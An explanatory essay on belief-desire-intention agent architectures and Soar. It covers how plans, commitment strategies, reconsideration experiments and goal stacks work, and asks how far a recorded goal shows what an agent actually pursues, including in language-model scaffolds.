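# Belief-desire-intention architectures as a precedent for inspectable agent goals

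## What is a belief-desire-intention agent, and what would make its goals inspectable?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it aims to bring about and what it has committed to doing. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and engineers later used it in air-traffic management, fault diagnosis for the space shuttle and simulated air combat. Because the records are separate and labelled, a person can look up a running agent's goals. Since about 2023, researchers have also placed language models, the systems behind chatbots, inside BDI agents, and it is much less clear what a person learns from looking up a goal in those agents.

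Take an imaginary robot that carries parcels around an office building. Partway through a morning its memory might hold this:

- Beliefs: the robot is in the lobby; the robot is holding parcel 12; parcel 15 is in the mail room; the lift is working; the battery stands at 60 per cent.
- Goals: parcel 12 is in room 204; parcel 15 is in room 310.
- Intentions: deliver parcel 12 by lift (parcel picked up; next step, call the lift).

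The facts on the first line make up the robot's belief base. The robot has two goals but has committed to only one so far, so parcel 15 is not yet among its intentions. The intention came from a plan, which in this field means a stored recipe. A plan has a triggering event (here, the arrival of a delivery goal), a context condition (a test on the beliefs, here that the lift is working) and a body of actions and subgoals. Together, the plans form the plan library, which engineers wrote by hand in the classical systems. A fixed program called the interpreter selects plans and carries out the intentions step by step.

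### Why intentions get a record of their own

A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a separate record of its intentions, which needs justifying because beliefs and goals seem sufficient for choosing an action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argued that explaining human action by desires and beliefs alone leaves out planning. On his theory, intentions are parts of larger, mostly unfinished plans and play a role that desires and beliefs cannot. Many philosophers had held the view he rejected, on which someone who raises an arm intending to hail a cab simply wants a cab and believes that raising the arm will get one.

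In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding at the time. People may have little time to deliberate when they need to act, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later conduct. A desire doesn't help with either, because it still competes with other desires. Bratman's example, which Williams quotes for engineering students in *Practical reasoning agents*, is a wish to play basketball in the afternoon. The wish competes with his other wishes, but once he intends to play, "the matter is settled" and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

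Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, had already noted that different rules apply to desires and intentions. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. People also sometimes settle on one of several options that look equally attractive given everything they want and believe, which suggests that settling on an option involves more than wanting and believing.

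An intention guides later reasoning by posing problems and ruling out some solutions. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he must work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves only the cab and the bus to compare. Intentions save effort in this way only if they are fairly stable. Bratman therefore accepts that it can be reasonable to act on an old intention even when reconsidering it would have led one to drop it, because reconsidering may take more effort than it is worth.

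Philosophers still dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a dilemma for the theory. A habit of sticking to plans may benefit someone over a lifetime and still lead to a poor action today. If the value of the habit counts as a reason for today's action, a foolish decision can help justify itself. If it doesn't count, the theory seems to recommend acting irrationally to preserve a useful habit. Others, including Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, reject the premise that intentions are distinct states. A programmer can leave most of this open, because a separate record of commitments may save computation whether or not human intentions reduce to something else.

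### A design for agents with limited time to think

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They objected that both existing traditions ignored the time reasoning takes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, treated the agent as if it could compute the best option at every instant, while planning programs were designed as if the world would not change until the plan was ready.

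In their design, a means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the agent's unfinished plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes further options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then discards any proposal that conflicts with existing plans. The remaining options go to deliberation, a slow process that weighs them against each other and produces new intentions. The filter must take little computation compared with deliberation, or it would serve no purpose. Because plans rest on incomplete knowledge, the design also includes an override, which lists conditions under which an incompatible option still goes to deliberation.

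Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. In one scenario, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. The override makes Rosie reconsider, and turning the contrast back up saves the price of a new tube. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie reconsiders and correctly concludes that repair is slightly better, but the benefit is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third, Rosie comes across a spare tube of a slightly different type and carries on without considering it, which is the right policy if the difference is small. No setting of the override gets every case right. Making it less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but causes the agent to miss more real opportunities, and making it more sensitive does the opposite. Bratman and colleagues offered a specification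 but no working program, and the override was among the parts they left to be designed.

Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) gives an engineering version of the argument, with air-traffic management as the test case. An agent needs stored beliefs because it can sense only part of its surroundings at a time, and it needs a representation of its objectives because it may have several that can't all be achieved together. It needs intentions because its surroundings change quickly. Conventional software runs a chosen procedure to the end regardless of changes, which is risky, while decision theory requires a new calculation after every change, which may never leave time to act. Their system OASIS, then on trial with live radar data at Sydney airport, took a middle course. Its sequencing agent chose a landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that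 the next one could make its assigned time. The agent did not recalculate when the wind shifted if every assigned time was still feasible.

### A philosophy, a logic and a family of programs

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) distinguishes three things called "BDI": Bratman's philosophy of action, a body of formal logic, and the programs that use beliefs, desires and intentions as their main data structures. A claim about one need not hold for the others. In particular, a theorem in the logic may have little bearing on a given program.

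The logic began with Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which built intention out of goals and a rule for dropping them. They define an agent as having a persistent goal if it has the goal that some condition will eventually hold, believes that the condition does not hold yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes that the condition has come about or never will. Intending an action is roughly having a persistent goal to have knowingly done it. Their story of Willie, a household robot, which Williams retells, shows how much the dropping rule matters. The first Willie agrees to fetch a beer and then does something else. An improved model brings the beer even after its owner has cancelled the order. A third picks up the owner's last bottle, starts towards him and smashes it on the way. Its specification allowed it to drop a commitment that had become impossible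 to achieve, and breaking the bottle made this one impossible.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intention its own operator, INTEND, alongside BEL for belief and GOAL for goals. Each operator has a set of possible worlds, and each world is a tree whose branches are the courses events could still take. An agent believes a statement at a given moment if it is true in every world its beliefs allow, and goals and intentions are defined the same way. Every world the beliefs allow must contain a smaller tree that the goals allow, and each of those must contain a smaller one that the intentions allow, so the options narrow from belief to goal to intention. But a world the intentions allow need not lie inside one the beliefs allow. A patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts can therefore intend the filling without intending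 the pain.

Their logic also allows different commitment strategies, which are rules for when an agent keeps or drops an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops an intention that is no longer among its goals.

The programs go back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which could start acting on a partly worked-out plan and change its goals along the way. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a test in which PRS controlled Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, in a space-station scenario with navigation and emergency tasks. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne then built a successor, dMARS. In 1996 Rao condensed the common core of PRS and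 dMARS into a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L), partly to bring the logic and the programs closer together. JACK, a commercial system written in Java, brought the same ideas to industry from the late 1990s. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner's Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, followed in the 2000s and became a common choice for research.

None of this required a program to store its goals where people could read them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) state explicitly that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a matching data structure for each. They included these structures for two reasons. The first is that identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions are useful when the system has to communicate with people or other programs. The second is a prediction that they "can be expected to simplify" building, maintaining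 and verifying the system. The main supporting figure comes from an air-combat simulator, where changing pilots' tactics took two months when the tactics were written as FORTRAN rules and less than a day when they were written as plans. This large improvement is better evidence for readable plans than for readable goals. Their practical system also made compromises, holding only simple facts about the present and storing each intention as an ordinary run-time stack of partly executed plans, which a programmer can read more easily than an air-traffic controller can.

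### Language models and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. By itself it only produces text. A scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts, memory and tools around the model that make it act as an agent. Typically, the code assembles a prompt from instructions, a stated goal and a log of events so far, and the model writes what to do next. The code then carries that out, for instance by running a search or editing a file, adds the result to the log and calls the model again. The goal slot is the place in the prompt or data that holds the goal.

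Agiollo and Omicini observe that many such agents store their picture of the world as text, which maps easily onto a belief base even where the designers never mention one. The resemblance is weaker in how the agents choose actions. A BDI interpreter matches goals to plan triggers by a fixed rule that anyone can look up. In a scaffold, the choice of the next action for a goal usually depends on the network's weights, which nobody can yet read as a list of goals.

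### Three tests for a goal record

"Inspectable" could mean several things, and an agent's goals can be inspectable in one sense but not the others. The three tests below are a working way to compare the older systems with the newer ones, not a standard from the BDI literature. A goal record is readable if a person can find the goal and understand it. It is operative if the goal in it drives what the agent does. The direct way to check this is to change only the record and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The record is complete if no goal outside it also drives the behaviour.

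The parcel robot's goal list can be readable but still fail to be operative or complete. Suppose a programmer hard-coded the route to room 204. The goal list contains the entry "parcel 12 is in room 204", and the robot goes there, but if someone changes the entry to room 310, the robot still goes to 204. The entry is readable but not operative, because the goal label, meaning the words in the goal slot, no longer matches the operative goal, the outcome that the agent's behaviour in fact serves. Now suppose the programmer fixes this fault but adds a routine that sends the robot to its charger whenever the battery runs low, without adding an entry to the goal list. The delivery goal is readable and operative again, but the list is incomplete, so a reader who relies on it won't expect the robot to turn round in the corridor to recharge.

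OASIS contains a real case of this. An aircraft agent's desire was to arrive at its assigned time, which it could do in many ways, including flying low at full speed. The engineers wrote plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so a preference for saving fuel shaped every route the agent could choose. As Rao and Georgeff describe the system, that preference lay in the selection of plans, not in the agent's stated objective. Someone could have inferred it from the plan library, but mainly by noticing which routes were missing.

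The 1991 logic also treats the two properties differently. Under one of its axioms, INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), an agent that intends a basic action *e* will attempt it, so intentions to perform single actions are operative by definition. Rao and Georgeff note that the axiom still allows the agent to do things it never intended. To prove a more useful theorem about agents reaching their goals, they had to add completeness as a separate assumption, requiring that the agent act only on its intentions.

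When an agent uses a language model, making its goals readable takes almost no extra work, since the goal slot usually holds a plain English sentence. But no axiom or matching rule in the scaffold's code ensures that the model will act on that sentence, or on that sentence alone.

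## How does such an agent turn a goal into action?

The interpreter in a classical BDI agent turns recorded goals into action by repeating one short loop for as long as the agent runs. Rao and Georgeff published the standard version in 1995. The loop reads and changes the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and uses a queue of events the agent may need to respond to, such as a sensor reading or a new goal.

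Suppose the request to deliver parcel 15 has just arrived while the parcel robot stands in the lobby holding parcel 12. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Generate options. The interpreter reads the event queue and lists courses of action that would answer what it finds there. The robot could fetch parcel 15 by the lift or by the stairs.
2. Deliberate. The interpreter selects some of these options, or none.
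3. Update intentions. The selected options join the agent's intentions, and the robot now has a commitment to parcel 15 as well as a goal.
4. Execute. If an intention calls for a basic action at this moment, the agent performs it. Here the robot calls the lift for parcel 12.
5. Take in new events. Whatever has happened outside during the pass joins the queue. Internal events, such as a new subgoal, join it as they occur.
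6. Drop what has succeeded. Once parcel 12 is in room 204, the desire and the intention to deliver it both go.
7. Drop what has become impossible. If parcel 15 has fallen into the shredder, the robot drops that desire and that intention too.

Basic actions are small, and the interpreter checks the event queue after each one, so the agent can still detect a fire alarm during a long delivery.

Rao and Georgeff present this loop as an idealisation, and it would not work as a real program. In the theory behind it, an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, but no algorithm can check in general whether a statement follows. Even where a proof exists, finding it could take arbitrarily long, and the robot would stand still while it searched. The Procedural Reasoning System and dMARS kept the loop but simplified what it works on.

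The robot's belief base holds only plain facts about the present, so it can store "the lift is working" but not "either the lift or the stairwell is blocked", and it has no general rules for deriving further facts. A search through stored plans replaces reasoning about how to reach a goal. This makes generating options much faster, but, as Wooldridge puts it in the slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, "an agent with no plans has no options". Each intention is kept as a run-time stack, the same device that programming languages use to remember which procedure called which. In the logic, an intention picks out entire possible futures, whereas the stack holds only the plans now in progress, and the interpreter chooses how to meet a later subgoal when it gets there. Someone reading the stack can therefore see that the robot will have to reach the third floor, but not yet how it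 will get there.

### The form of a plan

Every plan in Rao's language AgentSpeak(L) has the same form:

```
triggering event : context condition <- body.
```

In the triggering event, a plus sign marks something new and an exclamation mark indicates a goal to achieve. So `+!go_home` means that the agent has gained a goal to go home, while `+raining` means that it has gained a belief that it is raining. Most BDI programs treat a new goal as another event.

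The context condition can contain variables, so one stored plan may yield several candidates. If a plan for fetching a parcel requires a free trolley and the robot knows of two, the interpreter finds two versions of the plan to choose from. In AgentSpeak(L) programs, a condition such as `not raining` usually holds whenever the belief base contains no entry for rain, so an agent that has never checked the weather acts as though the weather were dry.

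A step in a plan's body can be a basic action, a query to the belief base (marked `?`) or a subgoal (marked `!`). A subgoal becomes a new event, which needs its own plan.

When an event comes up, the interpreter first finds the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event. It then evaluates their context conditions to find the applicable ones and selects one. If the event came from outside, the selected plan starts a new stack. If the event was a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the stack that produced the subgoal, and the plan underneath waits. When the top plan has no steps left, the interpreter removes it and returns to the one below. Rao's definition leaves three choices to whoever builds the system: which event to handle next, which applicable plan to use, and which intention to advance.

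### Going home by train, bus or bicycle

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, illustrate all this with an agent that has three ways of getting home. In AgentSpeak(L) style, its plan library looks roughly like this:

```
+!go_home : train_imminent
    <- walk_to_station; !confirm_train; catch_train; walk_home.

+!go_home : not raining & have_bicycle
    <- cycle_home.

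+!go_home : true
    <- walk_to_bus_stop; check_buses; catch_bus; walk_home.

+!confirm_train : true
    <- read_departure_board; check_on_time.
```

In the original, confirming the train is a single action. Winikoff and Cranefield note that any step could instead be an event with its own plans, and treating the confirmation as an event here gives the stack a second layer. The context condition `true` means the bus plan always applies.

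The table follows the agent through a bad afternoon. The stack column shows the steps still to do, with the top plan first.

| Moment | Beliefs | Intention stack | What an observer could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal arrives | at office; train imminent; raining; have bicycle | empty; `+!go_home` is in the event queue | The agent has a new goal. The train and bus plans apply; rain rules out the bicycle plan. |
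| The interpreter selects the train plan | unchanged | train plan: walk to station, confirm train, catch train, walk home | The agent is going home by train and will walk to the station next. |
| The agent reaches the station | at station; train imminent; raining; have bicycle | confirm-train plan: read board, check on time; train plan: catch train, walk home | The agent is checking the train in order to catch it, and catching it in order to get home. |
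| The board shows a delay | at station; train late; raining; have bicycle | no plan in progress for `go_home`; train plan already tried | The punctuality check failed, and the train plan failed with it. The goal remains. |
| The interpreter selects the bus plan | unchanged | bus plan: walk to bus stop, check buses, catch bus, walk home | The goal is the same and the method has changed. |
| The agent finds a bus strike; the rain has stopped | at bus stop; train late; no buses; have bicycle | no plan in progress for `go_home`; train and bus plans already tried | Both plans have failed, and the bicycle plan now applies. |
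| The interpreter selects the bicycle plan | unchanged | bicycle plan: cycle home | The agent will cycle home. |

The delay makes `check_on_time` fail, so the confirm-train plan fails. The interpreter looks for another way to achieve `confirm_train` and finds none, so that subgoal fails, and so does the train plan. The interpreter then looks for another way to achieve `go_home`. In Winikoff and Cranefield's version, it re-evaluates the context conditions of the plans it hasn't yet tried. The bicycle plan, which rain had excluded at the office and at the station, therefore becomes available at the bus stop.

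An observer with access to this memory can answer most questions about the present. The beliefs and the plan library together explain why the agent didn't cycle at first, and the stack shows what each step is for. But the beliefs, goals and stack don't explain why the agent took the train from the office, where the bus plan also applied. That choice came from the selection rule, which differs between platforms and may simply take whichever plan comes first in the file. While the agent was walking to the station, its memory also held no entry for "otherwise, take the bus", because the interpreter works out the alternative only after a failure, from whatever the agent believes by then.

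`cycle_home` may well fail too, because its context condition tests whether the agent has a bicycle, not whether the bicycle is at the bus stop, and the bicycle is presumably still at the office. An observer could catch this mistake in the trace, but the agent could not.

### What retrying achieves

BDI platforms most commonly recover from a failed plan by trying another applicable one. This differs from backtracking in a planning program, which discards steps before any of them have been carried out. If a BDI agent walks to the station and its plan to take the train then fails, its plan to take the bus has to start from the station.

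Trying another plan when one fails can make an agent much more reliable, as Winikoff and Cranefield show with a simple model. Every goal has three plans, and any action fails 5 per cent of the time. Each plan for the top goal contains four actions and three subgoals, and each plan for a subgoal is a single action. Without retrying, the agent picks one plan per goal, so seven actions must all succeed, and the top goal fails about 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). With retrying, a subgoal fails only if three separate actions fail, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. A plan for the top goal still fails about 19 per cent of the time, almost always because of its own four actions, but all three plans fail only 0.64 per cent of the time.

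Retrying makes a bigger difference as tasks get deeper. With four layers of goals instead of two, the failure rate is 98 per cent without retrying, because so many actions have to succeed, and 0.86 per cent with it.

The model assumes that failures are independent and that an untried plan always applies. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance at each attempt that no remaining plan applies, the failure rate with retrying rises to 9.4 per cent for two layers and 16.5 per cent for four. Independence is also doubtful, since the storm that delays the train may stop the buses too. The very low failure rates therefore apply to an agent whose engineers have supplied real alternatives for every situation it meets. Retrying also greatly increases the number of paths a run can take, which makes the agent harder to test.

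Platforms differ in how they handle failed plans. Jason creates a failure event, and the programmer can write a plan that responds to it, including one that reproduces the usual retrying. 2APL lets the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Both are more flexible but leave more work to the programmer. A cruder method would post the goal again without recording which plans had failed, but then the agent could keep choosing the train plan forever.

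### When to drop an intention

When the agent changes plans, it keeps its goal. Its commitment strategy determines whether it should give up on getting home at all. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic defines the blind, single-minded and open-minded strategies precisely. In the formulas below, φ is the condition the agent intends to bring about, and I is short for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will eventually hold whichever way events branch. U means "until", and "optional" means on at least one branch.

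- Blind: I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ))
- Single-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- Open-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps trying to get home after learning that every road has closed, while a single-minded one gives up. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it merely becomes unsure, because the formula requires only that it lack the belief that there is a way home. An open-minded agent might give up because a friend has offered it a bed in town and getting home is no longer a goal. In this logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable, so an open-minded agent gives up whenever a single-minded one would, and in some other cases.

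Willie, the household robot that brought a beer after its owner had cancelled the order, could have been blind or single-minded, since the beer was still obtainable. An open-minded Willie would have stopped, provided the cancellation removed the goal. Rao and Georgeff don't recommend one strategy for every purpose, but they single out as particularly interesting a mixture in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent may change its aims freely, but once it has chosen a way of achieving one, it doesn't reconsider that choice while that way still looks possible.

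In the practical systems, an agent's commitment strategy depends on what the interpreter checks and when. The 1995 loop drops both achieved and impossible intentions, so an agent that runs it as written is not blindly committed. Rao and Georgeff also describe an optional step at the end of the loop that holds back information about changes to the intentions. By choosing which of these changes reach the option generator, a programmer can vary the agent's degree of commitment without changing its plans.

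In Winikoff and Cranefield's cycle, however, "impossible" means only that no untried plan applies. Without its bicycle, the agent at the bus stop would give up on going home even if it were beside a taxi rank, because nobody had written a plan for taking a taxi. An observer who found the goal gone could conclude that the agent had no applicable plans left to try, but not that it had any evidence that it couldn't get home.

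### How often to reconsider

Checking whether an intention still makes sense takes time that the agent could spend acting. Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of the simulated world from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which an agent moves tiles around a grid and scores points by filling holes. Holes appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. Bold agents never reconsidered before finishing a plan, while cautious agents reconsidered after every action. The usual measure in these experiments is effectiveness, the agent's score relative to what it could have scored. According to Wooldridge's summary, bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better,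 because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared nearby.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, where tiles had shapes and the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles. The experiment tested every combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. As the world sped up, the benefit of commitment grew and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few distractions and leaves plenty of time to think about them, so ignoring them saves little. In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a small share of the available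 tasks, and it loses more by ignoring each opportunity.

Commitment never became a handicap in Pollack's experiment, but it did in Kinny and Georgeff's, according to the summary of their work. A later study suggests that the time planning takes may account for much of the difference. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge varied this time directly, making each new plan take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their agents moved around a grid of 20 by 20 squares for 15,000 steps, with 25 trials per setting and rates of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of about 28. When a plan took four steps, the cautious agent did badly because it made a new plan before every move and so spent about four of every five steps planning.

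The bold agent's early lead when planning carries no penalty is a little puzzling, since reconsidering should then have no downside. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that it helps to stick with a plan when little is changing.

Their main proposal was to let the agent decide for itself when to reconsider. Ideally it would do so only when reconsidering would change its intentions, but it can't know that without doing the work. Their adaptive agent uses an estimate instead. It carries on if

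distance to the chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

and otherwise reconsiders. If the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have probably appeared since it last deliberated, the agent continues towards a hole 4 squares away but thinks again about one 7 squares away. With free planning, this agent outperformed both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning was expensive it was about as effective as the bold agent and made far fewer moves. It had an advantage that few real agents enjoy, because the experimenters told it how quickly holes come and go and kept those rates constant. Even so, someone who wants to know when it will abandon a hole needs only the inequality and three numbers from its belief base.

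### Why a person can follow the loop

Winikoff and Cranefield set out their execution cycle in about twenty lines of pseudocode. Real interpreters do the same job but are longer, mainly because they have to interleave several intentions. The pseudocode contains nothing about home, trains or rain. If an engineer replaces the plan library with one for traffic lights, the same interpreter will run traffic lights. The interpreter has no aims of its own and doesn't change while the agent runs. Whatever such an agent pursues must therefore come from the goals people give it and the plans they write, and a person can read both.

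A preference can still influence an agent's behavior without appearing as a goal, as the preference for saving fuel did in OASIS. A selection rule that always takes the cheapest applicable plan makes the agent save money, even though none of its listed goals is about money. Plan bodies may also contain ordinary program code, as in JACK, whose plan language includes all of Java, so a programmer can put almost any preference there. To find these preferences, a reader has to check the selection rule and the plan bodies as well as the goals.

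## How does Soar represent goals, and what does its goal stack show?

Soar, the other long-lived design with explicit goals, has no plan library. A Soar agent decides on one step at a time using many small if-then rules, whereas the parcel robot looks up a stored recipe. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) presented the design as an architecture for general intelligence. Researchers have since used it in robots, computer games and TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft. When the rules don't settle the next step, Soar treats finding out what to do as a new problem and works on that instead. These nested problems form what Soar's users commonly call the goal stack.

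### One decision at a time

Soar keeps its picture of the current situation in working memory and its rules in a separate long-term memory. An operator is a unit of action that the agent can select, and it may be as small as closing a gripper or as large as cleaning a room. The current Soar manual describes a cycle of five phases:

1. Input. New sensor data enter working memory.
2. Proposal. All rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some draw simple inferences, some propose operators and some compare the proposals.
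3. Decision. A fixed procedure selects one operator.
4. Application. Rules that match the selected operator carry it out by changing working memory or writing a motor command.
5. Output. The motor commands go to the outside world.

Soar represents the comparisons as preferences. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable (a candidate), rejected, best or worst, or as better or worse than another operator. The decision procedure applies preferences in a fixed order, first removing rejected candidates, then any that are worse than another candidate, and so on. If one operator is left, Soar selects it. If several are left and the rules have marked them as equally good, Soar by default picks one at random.

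In the manual's running example, three blocks called A, B and C stand on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six moves are possible at the start, because each block can go on either of the others. The rules propose all six and Soar picks one at random, although only moving B onto C leads straight to the tower. The goal plays no part in this choice and appears only in a single rule that halts the program once the tower is standing. A printout of the agent's working memory would therefore show blocks, positions and proposed moves but no description of the tower.

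### What happens when the agent gets stuck

An impasse is a failure to choose or apply an operator. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, distinguishes three kinds:

| Impasse | What has happened | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator. | A new proposal |
| Operator tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences are too few to decide between them or contradict one another. | Further preferences |
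| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next, usually because no rule carries it out. | Smaller steps that carry it out |

Soar responds to each of these impasses by creating a substate. The substate records the kind of impasse and links to the state above it, so its rules can read that state's contents. The same cycle then runs inside the substate, with its own operators and preferences. For instance, a robot that can't choose between two rooms can simulate entering each one and compare how close it would be to its destination. If the agent gets stuck again, Soar adds another substate below the first.

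The agent's rules also affect what it does in a substate. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) count 55 default rules for dealing with impasses. When operators tie, 33 of these rules set up a search through possible future moves. The missing knowledge can also come from outside the agent, as in recent experiments where a language model supplied it.

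Once a substate has produced what was missing, Soar keeps that result and deletes the rest of the substate. It also deletes a substate when events make it pointless, as in the manual's example of an agent that is deciding whether to put A or B on C when a child throws A out of the window. An entry in the stack is therefore good evidence that the agent faces that impasse now. It is weaker evidence that the agent lacks knowledge, because an operator no-change impasse also occurs while the agent waits for a slow physical action to finish.

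### A stack two levels deep

Soar's *Blocks-World (Hierarchical)* project gives the agent a gripper. `move-block` is the only operator at the top level. `pick-up` and `put-down` are one level down, and five operators that open, close or move the gripper are below those. The rules always determine which operator to choose, so the agent gets stuck only on how to carry one out.

Suppose the agent has decided to move B onto C. No rule carries out `move-block` directly, so Soar creates a substate, in which the rules propose `pick-up`. No rule carries out `pick-up` directly either, so Soar creates a second substate, in which the agent begins to move the gripper. Soar's *print* command has an option that lists the states and operators in the stack. In a simplified layout, an observer would see this:

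```
state 1 (top state)
   operator: move-block (B onto C)
   state 2 (impasse: no change on move-block)
      operator: pick-up (B)
      state 3 (impasse: no change on pick-up)
         operator: move-gripper-above (B)
```

The agent is moving its gripper above B to pick B up, and picking B up to put it on C. Once the gripper has lifted B, state 3 disappears, `put-down` replaces `pick-up` in state 2, and a new state 3 appears for the steps of putting B down. When B rests on C, only the top state remains.

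The tower appears nowhere in this stack. An agent that only wanted to clear space on the table could produce the same entries while moving B. To tell the two agents apart, an observer would have to print the full contents of the top state and, if those contents didn't describe a tower, read the rules.

### From goal slots to ordinary working memory

Laird and colleagues describe early Soar as having a stack of contexts, each with slots for a goal, a problem space (the states and operators under consideration), a state and an operator. Each context had exactly one goal, so the stack of contexts was also the goal stack. New goals arose only from impasses, and rules could not change the stack directly. *Soar User's Manual* (Laird, 1986) lists what the fourth version of Soar recorded for each new goal, including the kind of impasse, any candidates that had tied and the goal above it in the stack.

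The main example in the 1986 paper is the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. The top goal had a name, `solve-eight-puzzle`, and a link to a description of the desired board. One rule compared the current board with this description tile by tile. Changing the description gave Soar a different puzzle to solve, so the goal record was readable and also determined what Soar tried to do. It did so only because the programmer had attached the description and written rules that used it. Even in 1986, a programmer could leave the description out and use a test that recognised the goal instead. Such a test would suit chess, where checkmate covers a great many positions.

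Rosenbloom and colleagues describe the stack as having a task at the top and impasses below it. They say large tasks, such as configuring a computer, usually enter the stack as operators, and an agent with several tasks orders them by choosing between operators. A reader looking for the agent's aims would therefore learn more from the operators than from the goals Soar creates automatically, which all have the form "resolve this impasse".

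In Laird's 2022 account, working memory has no predefined structure for goals. Laird also prefers the word "substate" to the older "subgoal", because a state contains more than information about a subgoal. According to the manual, the names that programmers choose have no meaning to the architecture, and the blocks-world program would run just as well if its blocks were named "chandeliers". The same applies to a structure labelled "goal", which affects behaviour only if a rule tests it. Soar itself writes only a few labels, such as those for the selected operator, the type of impasse and the state above.

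In both versions, Soar creates only the goals of resolving impasses and the programmer supplies the rest, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But a reader no longer has a fixed place to start looking for the task goal. The stack shows which problem the agent is stuck on, and the task goal is whatever the rules treat as a goal.

Programmers partly make up for this with conventions. In *General guidance*, Marinier advises them to have the rules that apply an operator check the name of the current goal, because two goals in a complex agent may use operators with the same name. For the same reason, an observer may not be able to tell which goal an operator serves from its name in the stack.

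### How learning shortens the stack

Soar can learn from its impasses by a process called chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that fired to find the facts in higher states that the result depended on. It then builds a rule, called a chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. Where possible, Soar replaces particular objects with variables so that the chunk can apply to other blocks. The next time the conditions hold, the chunk supplies the result at once and the impasse doesn't arise.

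In the gripper project, the agent needs no substates on its second run if chunking was switched on during the first. An observer who printed the stack while B was moving would see `move-block` with nothing beneath it. Soar's episodic memory, which stores past experiences, doesn't preserve the first run's substates either, because it records only the top state after each decision. This limits what the agent could later explain about how it reached a decision.

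Chunking can also change what the agent does. When Rosenbloom and colleagues taught an earlier version of Soar to subtract multi-digit numbers, the chunks made it write all the column answers and borrowing marks at the same time. The researchers switched chunking off for the goals that involved writing on the page.

Some substates produce no chunk. Soar learns nothing when outside events remove the impasse, and it doesn't use chunking when a decision depends on numerical preferences, because the same situation might not produce the same choice again.

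Chunking makes the agent's reasoning less readable, but some of it can be recovered. A chunk is an ordinary rule, and the `print` command can list all the chunks an agent has learned. A reader can see when a chunk applies and what it does, but not which alternatives the agent compared before learning it.

Whether Soar still checks the task goal when it uses a learned chunk depends on where the programmer put the goal. If a description of the tower was in working memory and the rules in the substate tested it, the description becomes one of the chunk's conditions, and the chunk no longer applies if someone changes the description to a different tower. If the tower was instead written into a rule, as in the manual's example, the trace contains the positions of the blocks but no goal, so the chunk has no goal among its conditions. An engineer could then rewrite the rule for a different tower,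 and the old chunks would still make Soar favour moves towards the first. This follows from how Soar builds chunks, and it is a good reason to store task goals as data.

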